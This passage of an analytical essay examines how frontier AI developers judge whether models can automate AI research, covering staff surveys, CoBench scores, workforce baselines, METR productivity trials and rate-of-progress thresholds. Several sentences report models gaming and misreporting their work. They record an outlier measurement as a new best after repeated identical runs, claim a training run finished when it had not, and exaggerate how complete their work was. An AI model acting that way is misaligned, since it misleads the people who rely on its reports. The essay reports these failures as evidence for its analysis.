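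METR also objected to the reasoning that accompanied the survey. Anthropic had treated the lack of full automation as enough to call the risk low, although progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the research direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator of automation in other sciences without justifying that choice. METR thought the indicator was probably sound but wanted evidence.

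In the original version of the review, METR (2026) also called the miscounted answer a significant problem. It suggested that an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to restore the word "modest", which the form had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding. The Risk Report had left the word out, which made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was. METR wrote a second version of its review assuming Anthropic would make both changes. Neither change addresses the answer options, which limit what the survey can show no matter how carefully Anthropic reports it.

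METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, so it relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the months of public use during which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of science. The review was a pilot in which Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not do so and redacted nothing.

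### The Claude Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic repeated the exercise two months later with 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as one had before, but this time it published the answers without holding one.

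| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers above "unlikely" | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Follow-up | With those five only | None |
| Result as published | None met the threshold | One said already, four said a 50% chance |

The published results suggest that opinion shifted sharply between the two models, but the first answers barely moved, even though Mythos Preview was one of the biggest jumps in capability that Anthropic has reported. With samples this small, chance could hide a real change. Staff may also have raised their standard as the models improved, since people who use a strong model every day may come to notice mainly what it still can't do.

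Anthropic described the survey results as "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a drop-in junior researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that Anthropic should instead ask whether the results are inconsistent with the model being a replacement (his sentence contains an apparent slip, which a LessWrong commenter corrected). They are not inconsistent, because if a model had reached that level, it would be quite likely that a few people surveyed had noticed and most had not yet. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either possibility.

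### The judgement of one officer

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not treat the survey as decisive. Its main stated reason was that it had used the model extensively in its daily work and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, who had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic considered the judgement informed but conceded that its basis was hard to show to others, because the model did so well on anything precise enough for a formal test.

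To show the basis for its assessment, Anthropic published several of its model's failures from internal use. In one, an employee asked for a tutorial on adapting code to a different chip and had to correct four factual errors in it. A "triple-check" that the employee requested found four more, including a function that did not exist. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the run's target for its progress. In another case, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's API handles certain messages, then disproved both when the employee told it to run a test. A third employee asked for faster code. After improving it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

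The model had the knowledge to avoid most of these errors but failed to check, which is a serious flaw in a researcher who works alone for a week. The examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Anthropic selected them to illustrate the model's limitations. Junior researchers also misread dashboards and report flattering measurements. In his later commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the reported failures seemed no worse than one would expect from a junior employee.

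The officer's judgement has remained Anthropic's most important evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, again named daily use as the most significant factor. The remaining weaknesses were "more modest" than those of some earlier models. Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored important instructions and sometimes destroyed its own work. This time Anthropic quoted no specific cases and reported no new staff survey.

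### CoBench

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report introduced a more systematic source of evidence called CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. For each problem, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from when the engineers were still facing it. Another model grades its answer against a rubric based on the cause that the engineers identified, which the snapshot doesn't contain.

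This is closer to the substitution test than the older suites were. The problems come from the firm's own work, nobody simplified them for a benchmark, and the evidence is scattered through a large, untidy record. The engineers found the cause, so a correct answer exists.

Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz's account of the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85%. Model 2 scored eight points higher than Mythos Preview but 22 points below that level.

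These percentages cover only the harder problems, because Anthropic first removed those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If Mythos Preview reliably solved half of the problems Anthropic collected, and Model 2 solved those too, Model 2's 62.8% on the other half would amount to about 81% of the whole collection. If Anthropic later removed the problems that Model 2 solves reliably, every score would fall and an 85% mark would be harder to reach, even though replacing a researcher would require the same ability as before.

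The justification for 85% is the weakest part of the test. In the September system card, Anthropic says it thinks a full substitute would score "at least" 85% and that the true level could be much higher, but it doesn't explain how it chose the figure. A mark below 100% makes sense, since the grading model will make mistakes and some snapshots may lack a clue that the engineers had, such as something said in conversation. The obvious way to set the mark would be to test Anthropic engineers who hadn't worked on the problems on the same snapshots, but the system card reports no such comparison. If skilled engineers scored 65% under the same conditions, Model 2 would already be about as good as they are at this part of the job, whereas if they scored 95%, the 85% mark would be too low.

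The ranking of models raises another doubt. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on a somewhat larger set of problems, but Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested this might be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tends to investigate for less time on the same budget. That may well be right, but Anthropic was trusting its staff's impressions over a test that is partly meant to check them.

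Even a perfect score on CoBench would not show that a model could replace the research staff, because each problem starts after someone has noticed that something is wrong, and people have already solved all of them. Like the earlier tests, CoBench can only rule out that ability. It is harder than they are, but Anthropic will need another way to assess models once one passes 85%.

### Tests at OpenAI

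OpenAI has similarly tested whether agents can replicate state-of-the-art AI research papers, which it proposed as a measure of model autonomy under the 2023 version of its framework. In its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, it also reported a test built on the same idea as CoBench, using 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from its own history that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Replicating a paper is easier in one respect, because the paper already identifies the idea that worked. The bottlenecks are more realistic, but with only 20 of them, each problem changes the score by five percentage points.

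OpenAI's High level concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's existing researchers, so measuring it requires comparing researchers who have the model with researchers who don't. Neither exercise makes that comparison. A model could save researchers a great deal of time even if it solves few bottlenecks alone, and could save them little despite solving many if they have to check every answer. Tests of unaided work suit Anthropic's and Google's substitution criteria better than OpenAI's threshold.

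### Knowing the job and having a stake in the answer

The argument for letting a firm judge its own model is that its staff know the work. Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. In February and April, when automated tests were no longer yielding new information, its staff identified the same weaknesses, including poor judgement and an inability to manage a week of ambiguous work. METR, an outside tester, later found something similar when it examined Mythos 5.1 over ten business days, using test access, benchmark scores from Anthropic and an interview with one of its researchers. Anthropic published the findings in the September system card. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, which has a clear measure of success, but fell below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR concluded that the model probably could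 not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

People who do the job are better at describing a model's faults than at judging whether it has crossed a capability threshold. An engineer who has used a model for a month can report that it doesn't verify its claims. To judge the threshold, the engineer must also forecast whether the firm could fix that fault in three months and whether it would then need fewer engineers. Doing the job every day gives no particular skill at these forecasts about technology and management.

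Anthropic's staff could be biased in either direction. Employees with shares in the company gain if it avoids costly restrictions, and most people would rather not report that software can do their job. But people who build a model may overrate it, and some of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI and may be quick to see danger. These biases could partly cancel out. The firm's own choices are more of a concern, because Anthropic wrote the questions, decided whose answers needed clarifying, set the 85% mark and chose which failures to publish, all while knowing which result would bring extra obligations.

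A firm could remove much of that discretion with little effort. It could fix the wording and the pass mark before the model exists, collect percentages anonymously, and clarify either every answer or none. It could also mix a model's work with that of recent hires and have managers grade both without knowing which is which. METR has recommended some steps of this kind, including neutral wording, a larger sample and a clear account of how long each person had used the model.

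Outside evidence has so far made up for weaknesses in Anthropic's own evidence, but it may be harder to get for the models that matter most. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 despite the flawed survey partly because the public had been using the model for months. Model 2 had the highest CoBench score in the August report, but Anthropic plans to keep it inside the company, so there will be no record of public use to check the company's judgement against.

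## How the yardstick moves when the workforce changes

Anthropic's surveys and problem sets compare a model with the company's researchers, but those researchers now do much of their work with the same models. An employee who judges whether Claude could replace a junior colleague might picture that colleague working with Claude, without it, or as junior researchers did in 2024. The answer can depend on which of these the employee pictures, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's current substitution test specifies which one to use.

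### Three baselines

A baseline is the condition against which a firm measures a change in output. Three are available here:

- A fixed-date baseline is the staff as they worked at a stated time, with the tools they had then.
- An AI-assisted baseline is the staff as they work now, with all their AI tools.
- A no-AI counterfactual is an estimate of what the same staff would achieve now without AI tools.

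Suppose a person working alone produces 1 unit of research a month, a model working alone produces 3, and the two together produce 4.5. Suppose also that in 2024 the same person produced 1.1 units a month with the help of an early chatbot.

| Baseline | Output to match | Does the model alone (3 units) match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date (2024) | 1.1 | Yes |
| AI-assisted | 4.5 | No |
| No-AI counterfactual | 1 | Yes |

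The fixed-date baseline and the no-AI counterfactual are nearly the same because the same person appears in both. They differ more when the firm hires different people. If each current employee could produce 3.5 units without AI, the model would still outperform the 2024 staff but would fall short of the current staff, even if they worked without AI.

### What the person still adds

In this example, dismissing the person would cut the firm's output by one third, from 4.5 units to 3, even though the model is three times as productive as the unaided person. The person's marginal contribution, which is what the pair produces minus what the model produces alone, is therefore 1.5 units. The person could produce only 1 unit without AI, so the model has made them more valuable while taking over most of the work.

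Let *m* be the model's output alone and *c* the output of the worker and model together. In general, the model can replace the AI-assisted worker without loss only if *m* is at least as large as *c*, so the worker's marginal contribution, *c* − *m*, must be zero or less. The worker's unaided output does not appear in this condition.

A model working alone will rarely outperform a person working with it, because a sensible worker can leave the model alone whenever it works best by itself. The model can therefore replace an AI-assisted worker only when the worker's marginal contribution falls to about zero. A model that produced 30 units alone and 31 with a person would still fall slightly short. The exception is a firm that requires a person to approve every step, where the model may spend so much time waiting that the person reduces output.

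This assumes a single copy of the model, but a developer has no reason to run only one. If two copies can work on separate problems, they produce 6 units, which is more than the person and one copy produce together. Running the second copy half the time would cover the missing 1.5 units. Anthropic's cost limit would allow that half-time copy to cost up to five times as much as the person.

However, the firm could also give the second copy to the person. If the person still adds 1.5 units, the team of three produces 7.5 units, compared with 6 for the two copies alone, so dismissing the person would again reduce output. The answer therefore depends on whether the firm wants to maintain its present output or get the most from its computing budget. "Fully substitute" fits the first aim better, since a substitute only has to do what the replaced person did, but a developer in a race will care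 more about the second.

A second copy also tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If the person contributes those 1.5 units by catching an error that the model always makes, more copies will not catch it either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 account of how far Claude had taken over AI development, contains evidence on both sides. In one experiment, Claude agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

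Copies seem less able to replace judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path, and had models propose a next step without seeing what came later. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's proposal better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A firm that removed the researcher would therefore lose some good decisions as well as avoid some bad ones, and the net effect can't be worked out without knowing how often each kind of moment occurs.

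### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how its staff's work has changed:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024 level) | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| Output with AI compared with no AI, median staff estimate | None given | About 4 times, March 2026 |
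| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

These figures don't measure progress towards a substitution threshold. If an engineer merged 1 unit of code a day in 2024 and 8 units a day in 2026, and Claude wrote 80% of the 8, the remaining 1.6 units would exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. People probably wrote less than that, since Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated code and lines that its tracking missed. One employee reported not having written any code for about five months. But the share alone can't show how much human work Claude has displaced, because Claude may mostly be writing code that nobody would otherwise have written.

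Anthropic itself considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed why code output and productivity can diverge, though not all his colleagues share his view. If each piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, faster coding soon stops helping. A commenter gave the example of an engineer who spends half their time on other work. Even if coding took no time, that engineer could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore implies that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers are doing less of it for each line of code. If they are doing less of it, the extra lines are probably worth less.

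The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated its automation on Epoch AI's scale. Claude "leads" when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

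The same exercise put more than 90% of the work at collaboration or above, and none at full autonomy. Depending on which level they count, readers could conclude that Claude does nearly all of the work, about a quarter of it, or none of it without people. The zero is closest to Anthropic's substitution test, because the test requires full substitution. That is a strict reading, though, since a firm might be able to withdraw a supervisor who rarely intervenes.

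New work can also raise Claude's share of tasks without replacing anyone. Suppose people do 100 tasks and Claude leads none of them. If the firm adds 35 new tasks that Claude leads, Claude's share rises to 26%, although people still do all of the original work. Anthropic has examples of such additions. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. No manager would have assigned a person to this job, because it would have taken four years by the supervising engineer's estimate.

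### Which changes in staff move the threshold, and which way

As models improve, people's jobs increasingly consist of what AI cannot yet do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

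If a model learns to do sixteen of the twenty kinds of task in a job, it covers 80% of the job. Once the firm hands those tasks to the model, the person's job consists of the other four, and the model can do none of them. Full substitution still requires the same twenty abilities, so the threshold has not moved, but the firm's progress towards it has become harder to see.

The threshold becomes harder to reach if the job gains new tasks, such as supervising dozens of agents. Anthropic reports that its employees now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. A test that names a rank, such as "entry-level researcher", also gets harder if the work at that rank becomes more demanding. For example, an entry-level researcher who once ran experiments that a senior colleague had designed might now have to design them.

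A firm whose models do beginners' work may hire only exceptional beginners, which raises the standard a model must meet to replace one. If the firm stops hiring beginners, its staff can only compare the model with junior colleagues they remember. Each respondent's baseline is then fixed at a different past date, which nobody chose. This problem affects Anthropic's whole-staff test less, because the model must also replace senior researchers.

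That makes the whole-staff test sensitive to changes among the senior researchers. The people who are hardest to replace set the standard, so the firm gets further from the threshold when a brilliant researcher joins and closer when one leaves. AI may widen these swings, because the coding study also found that Claude does more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. Suppose an expert produces 2 units alone and 8 with the model from the earlier example. The expert's marginal contribution is 5 units, compared with the other worker's 1.5. If several such experts resigned, the firm would move closer to the threshold even though its research had probably slowed.

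When a firm reorganises its teams around agents, the threshold can move either way. Better documentation, automatic tests and written records of decisions let a model do more without asking anyone, so the same model comes closer to replacing the staff. But reorganisation also creates work for people. As the volume of code at Anthropic grew, human review became a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds to human review. Whether it could replace human reviewers depends on how many of the bugs they catch it would also catch, which the estimate does not measure.

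Reorganisation can change the unit of comparison. Google's test refers to "any team of researchers", and a team of ten might become one person directing agents. If the test is read as requiring a model to replace only one team, the model would then have to replace only that person. Anthropic's test refers to two job titles, research scientist and research engineer. If the company reclassified its best researchers as managers of agents, they would no longer count in the reference workforce, and the threshold would be easier to reach.

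Firms change their workforces for ordinary business reasons. They raise pay for the same kinds of reasons, and this loosens the cost condition. A change in the yardstick is therefore not evidence that a firm is manipulating its threshold. But two assessments a year apart may refer to very different groups of people, and readers could not tell unless the firm also described how its workforce had changed.

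### Measuring what people would do without AI

The no-AI counterfactual seems to avoid some of these problems because it removes the AI tools from the comparison. Researchers can measure it with a trial that randomly allows or forbids AI for a task. METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025. Fortune reported that the 16 experienced software developers who took part had expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet afterwards they still believed AI had made them faster.

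The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. The finding that people misjudge their own speed still matters, because firms rely heavily on staff estimates. Anthropic cites METR's research as one reason to think its staff's fourfold estimate is somewhat high.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes these figures probably understate the true effect and has decided to change the trial's design.

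The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the study would randomly bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

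A trial can understate the time AI saves if the developer withholds some tasks from it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours without AI and nine with it, and two tasks that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial will record a saving of only 10%.

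METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. Other problems would have remained even with willing participants. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not easily report how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of work, or produced work of a different quality, because they had agents.

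These difficulties undermine the no-AI counterfactual as a basis for a safety threshold. The people who will still work without AI are likely to be those who gain least from it, so they can't represent the rest of the staff. Workers also get used to AI. One developer likened working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If a laboratory switched off its AI tools, output might fall well below its 2024 level and then partly recover as people relearned old methods. The estimate of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output, would therefore depend on whether the laboratory measured output in the first week or the sixth month.

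A firm also loses more output by running the trial as AI improves, so it has less incentive to do so as the result becomes more important. If Anthropic's researchers produce four times as much with AI, each one who worked without it for a month would produce three quarters less.

Surveys are cheaper, but respondents still have to imagine the missing condition, and they can imagine it differently. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) separated "speed" uplift, the difference in how long tasks take, from "value" uplift, which concerns how much worthwhile work gets done. The two can differ widely. The 800 fixes at Anthropic would have taken a person four years, so the speed uplift is enormous, but the value uplift could be modest compared with whatever the engineer would have done instead. Anthropic reduced this problem in the poll of 130 research employees behind its fourfold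 figure by specifying projects that people would have worked on anyway.

Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic uses the no-AI comparison in its formal assessments. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Neither Anthropic nor outsiders can check that statement by direct comparison, because there is no version of the company working without AI to observe.

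### Whether the yardstick should move

The AI-assisted baseline at least describes people who exist, and there is a good argument for letting it change as they do. The loop these firms fear is complete only when models can build their successors without waiting for people. As long as researchers still contribute something essential, the firm depends on them, and they have a chance to notice what the models are doing. This argument changes little if a model can do everything a researcher did in 2024 but the researchers of 2026 have moved on to work it can't do.

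That argument is right about the final stage but neglects what can happen on the way there. Suppose that two further generations of the model bring these results:

| Model | Alone | With a person | Person's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Third | 27 | 32 | 5 |

No generation can replace the person without loss, so a firm that used the AI-assisted baseline with one copy of the model would report every generation as below the threshold. Yet research output grew sevenfold from the first generation to the third. The person's contribution also grew, although its share of the total fell from a third to less than a sixth.

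A person in that position may also be a weak check on the models, because people can remain essential to the output while understanding less and less of it. One employee whom Anthropic quotes described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

The argument for a fixed line is that a firm that promises precautions at a certain level of capability should not be able to raise that level by hiring better researchers or giving them better tools. If the baseline is staff working with AI, each new model makes the staff more productive and so raises the standard for replacing them. Outsiders who want to hold the firm to its promise would then need to know who works there, what tools they use and how their jobs have changed, whereas with a fixed line they would need only a good record of one period.

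A fixed threshold can become outdated, however. A model that matches a researcher of 2024 may eventually be so widely available that guarding one firm's copy achieves little. It would also be hard to justify halting a laboratory's development on the grounds that its model could do a job that no longer exists there. These objections apply mainly to the heaviest precautions. A fixed threshold is useful as an early warning because it stays still while everything else accelerates, and a false alarm does less harm than taking those precautions needlessly.

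A baseline set at a fixed date is better for detecting whether research has sped up, while one based on the present staff is better for detecting whether a firm can do without people. Anthropic's whole-staff test uses the present staff as its baseline, if "our entire set" means the staff with their current tools.

### OpenAI's 2024 baseline

OpenAI's High threshold is the closest of the three frameworks' thresholds to an early warning tied to a fixed date. 2024 was a good year to choose, at least judging by Anthropic's experience. The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote only a few percent of it before February 2025. A baseline from that period reflects the output of people who mostly did the work themselves, and small differences in the exact date would not matter.

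Fixing the baseline at 2024 still leaves it unclear whose ability is being measured. OpenAI compares a model's impact on "every OpenAI researcher" with "those researchers' 2024 baseline", but some of its current researchers were not at the company in 2024, and some may still have been students. If the baseline is each person's own ability in 2024, OpenAI would have to distinguish how much AI has helped a new graduate from how much experience has. If it is the ability of the typical OpenAI researcher in 2024, that problem disappears, but the comparison no longer matches the phrase "those researchers".

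OpenAI also doesn't specify the year of the mid-career engineer the model is supposed to match. An engineer hired in 2024 would have written most of their own code, while one hired in 2026 would work with a team of agents. With the figures from the first example, the 2024 engineer adds about 1 unit and the 2026 engineer adds 4.5, so the threshold could move more than fourfold even though its date is fixed. The reference to 2024 suggests that OpenAI means an engineer of that year, but stating the engineer's year would make this certain.

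Even a perfectly worded baseline needs evidence about 2024, and people's memories of how long work took then will become less reliable every year. OpenAI could preserve old projects with their code, staffing and completion times, and measure how quickly its current researchers finish comparable work with AI. That would hold the tasks constant as well as the baseline date. But the old tasks would gradually become less representative of what researchers do, and models may have trained on the solutions.

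OpenAI and Anthropic take a different approach in their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, where they fix the tools and leave the people unspecified. OpenAI compares how much a model helps a novice with how much the tools available in 2021 would. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Tools are easier to preserve than a workforce, because a firm can store an old model and run it again years later.

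METR tried a version of this approach for AI research in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and since all participants worked on the same task, nobody could withhold tasks. However, the pilot covered only one task, and models do best on tasks like this one that have a clear numerical score.

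A developer could likewise define its baseline as its staff working with a named model that it promises to keep. It could repeat the comparison each year with its current staff, so that staff changes would affect both groups equally. This would measure progress only since the chosen model, and Opus 4.6 was already so capable that Anthropic doubted whether it could rule out that the model had reached its old threshold. To measure progress since 2024, the developer would have to give some of its researchers a model from that year. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and researchers who refuse to work without AI might well refuse to work with a model that limited.

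## Thresholds based on the speed of progress

A developer crosses a rate-of-progress threshold when AI capabilities improve much faster than in a baseline period and AI itself plausibly explains much of the change. To apply this test, the developer doesn't have to decide whose job a model could do, or which tools that person would be using. The test can also detect a large speed-up that a substitution test would miss because the firm still employs all its researchers.

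### Anthropic's doubling test

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress has accelerated dramatically if four conditions hold:

- AI capabilities as a whole are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI in the research.
- That rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over an extended period, meaning at least three generations of models.
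- The automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend, if it continued, would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer triples its training computation in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

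An 18-fold year would fall well short, because growth of this kind compounds. The speed of progress relative to the baseline is a ratio of logarithms:

speed = ln(growth this year) / ln(growth in a normal year)

For 81-fold growth this gives 4.39 / 2.20, or 2. For 18-fold growth it gives only 1.3.

A firm could also reach 81-fold growth by spending more. If it trained with 27 times as much computation while its algorithms improved threefold as usual, the extra computation would explain the whole speedup, and Anthropic would not count it. If computation only tripled as usual, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Even in this simple example, doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, the part that researchers control.

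### Other baselines and other speeds

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reached AI R&D-5 if it could make the effective compute of the world's most capable model grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth in that period at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. By July, Anthropic had replaced that baseline with its own record of progress and an estimate of what it would achieve without AI.

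If 9-fold were Anthropic's actual baseline and not an illustration, 81-fold progress in a year would meet the July test but would equal only 1.2 years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. The older baseline has the advantage of being fixed. But it covers a period when developers were moving from fairly cheap training runs to very expensive ones, and a firm could double its present pace without coming near a threshold based on it.

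OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, measured by the time between generations of models. A model would have to bring about an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, in about four weeks, and the firm would have to keep up that pace for several months. If the baseline is 9-fold growth a year, five times the normal speed means growth of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold in a year. The high bar suits the consequence, a halt in development, but a firm that waited for it would have no early warning.

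Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. Anthropic's illustration equates such an increase with a doubling of the overall pace of progress. Google's later acceleration level refers to AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the firm judges what counts as "substantially".

| Threshold | Required speed | Baseline | Growth in effective compute over a year |
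|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | 2 times | Average for 2018–2024 | About 1,000-fold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 times | Expected rate without AI's help, and fastest extended rate without it | 81-fold |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | 5 times | 2024 | About 59,000-fold |
| Google DeepMind's example (2024) | 3 times, algorithms only | Not stated | 81-fold |
| Google, acceleration level | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

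Apart from the first row, the growth figures assume 9-fold growth in a normal year. Neither OpenAI nor Google has expressed its threshold this way, so the figures show only how much the tests differ.

### When AI only keeps progress from slowing

Research can get harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Suppose effective compute has grown 9-fold a year for several years, and would now grow only threefold without AI, but still grows 9-fold with it. Two threefold increases make a 9-fold increase, so progress is exactly twice as fast as it would be without AI, which satisfies the first of Anthropic's conditions. But progress is no faster than in earlier years, so it fails the comparison with the fastest past rate.

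Anthropic excluded this case in July, saying that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. Steady progress leaves people as much time as before to design safeguards between model generations. The past rate is also a more practical baseline, because a firm can look up how fast its models used to improve but can only estimate how fast they would be improving now without AI.

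But in this example AI is responsible for half of the firm's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the firm would struggle to do without it. The risk of sabotage, which Anthropic partly covers with a separate threshold, also depends on how much of the research the models do rather than on its pace. And if the models kept improving while the research stopped getting harder, the help that had kept progress steady could quickly begin to accelerate it, and the firm would have had no warning.

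The exclusion makes sense for the most expensive precautions, since a firm shouldn't have to take emergency measures just because AI kept its research from slowing down, but it is harder to defend for an early warning. Anthropic could keep the exclusion and still publish its estimate of progress without AI, so that readers could see its dependence on AI growing before the pace of progress changed.

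This case may have already occurred. Anthropic's August Risk Report put its Opus models on the old trend line, even though the company believed that AI was significantly speeding up its research. Zvi Mowshowitz found the two hard to reconcile. He considered whether progress was getting harder about as fast as AI was helping, but thought that explanation unlikely.

### METR's measurement

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR worked at Anthropic and tried to establish how much the pace of progress had changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

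*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. METR could date a model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A trend based on public releases would omit the models that Anthropic kept for itself and would be distorted whenever Anthropic delayed a release by a few months.

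The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks because a single benchmark stops being informative once models score near 100%. The index places models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones contribute to a single trend.

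After October 2025, scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier one at about 15.

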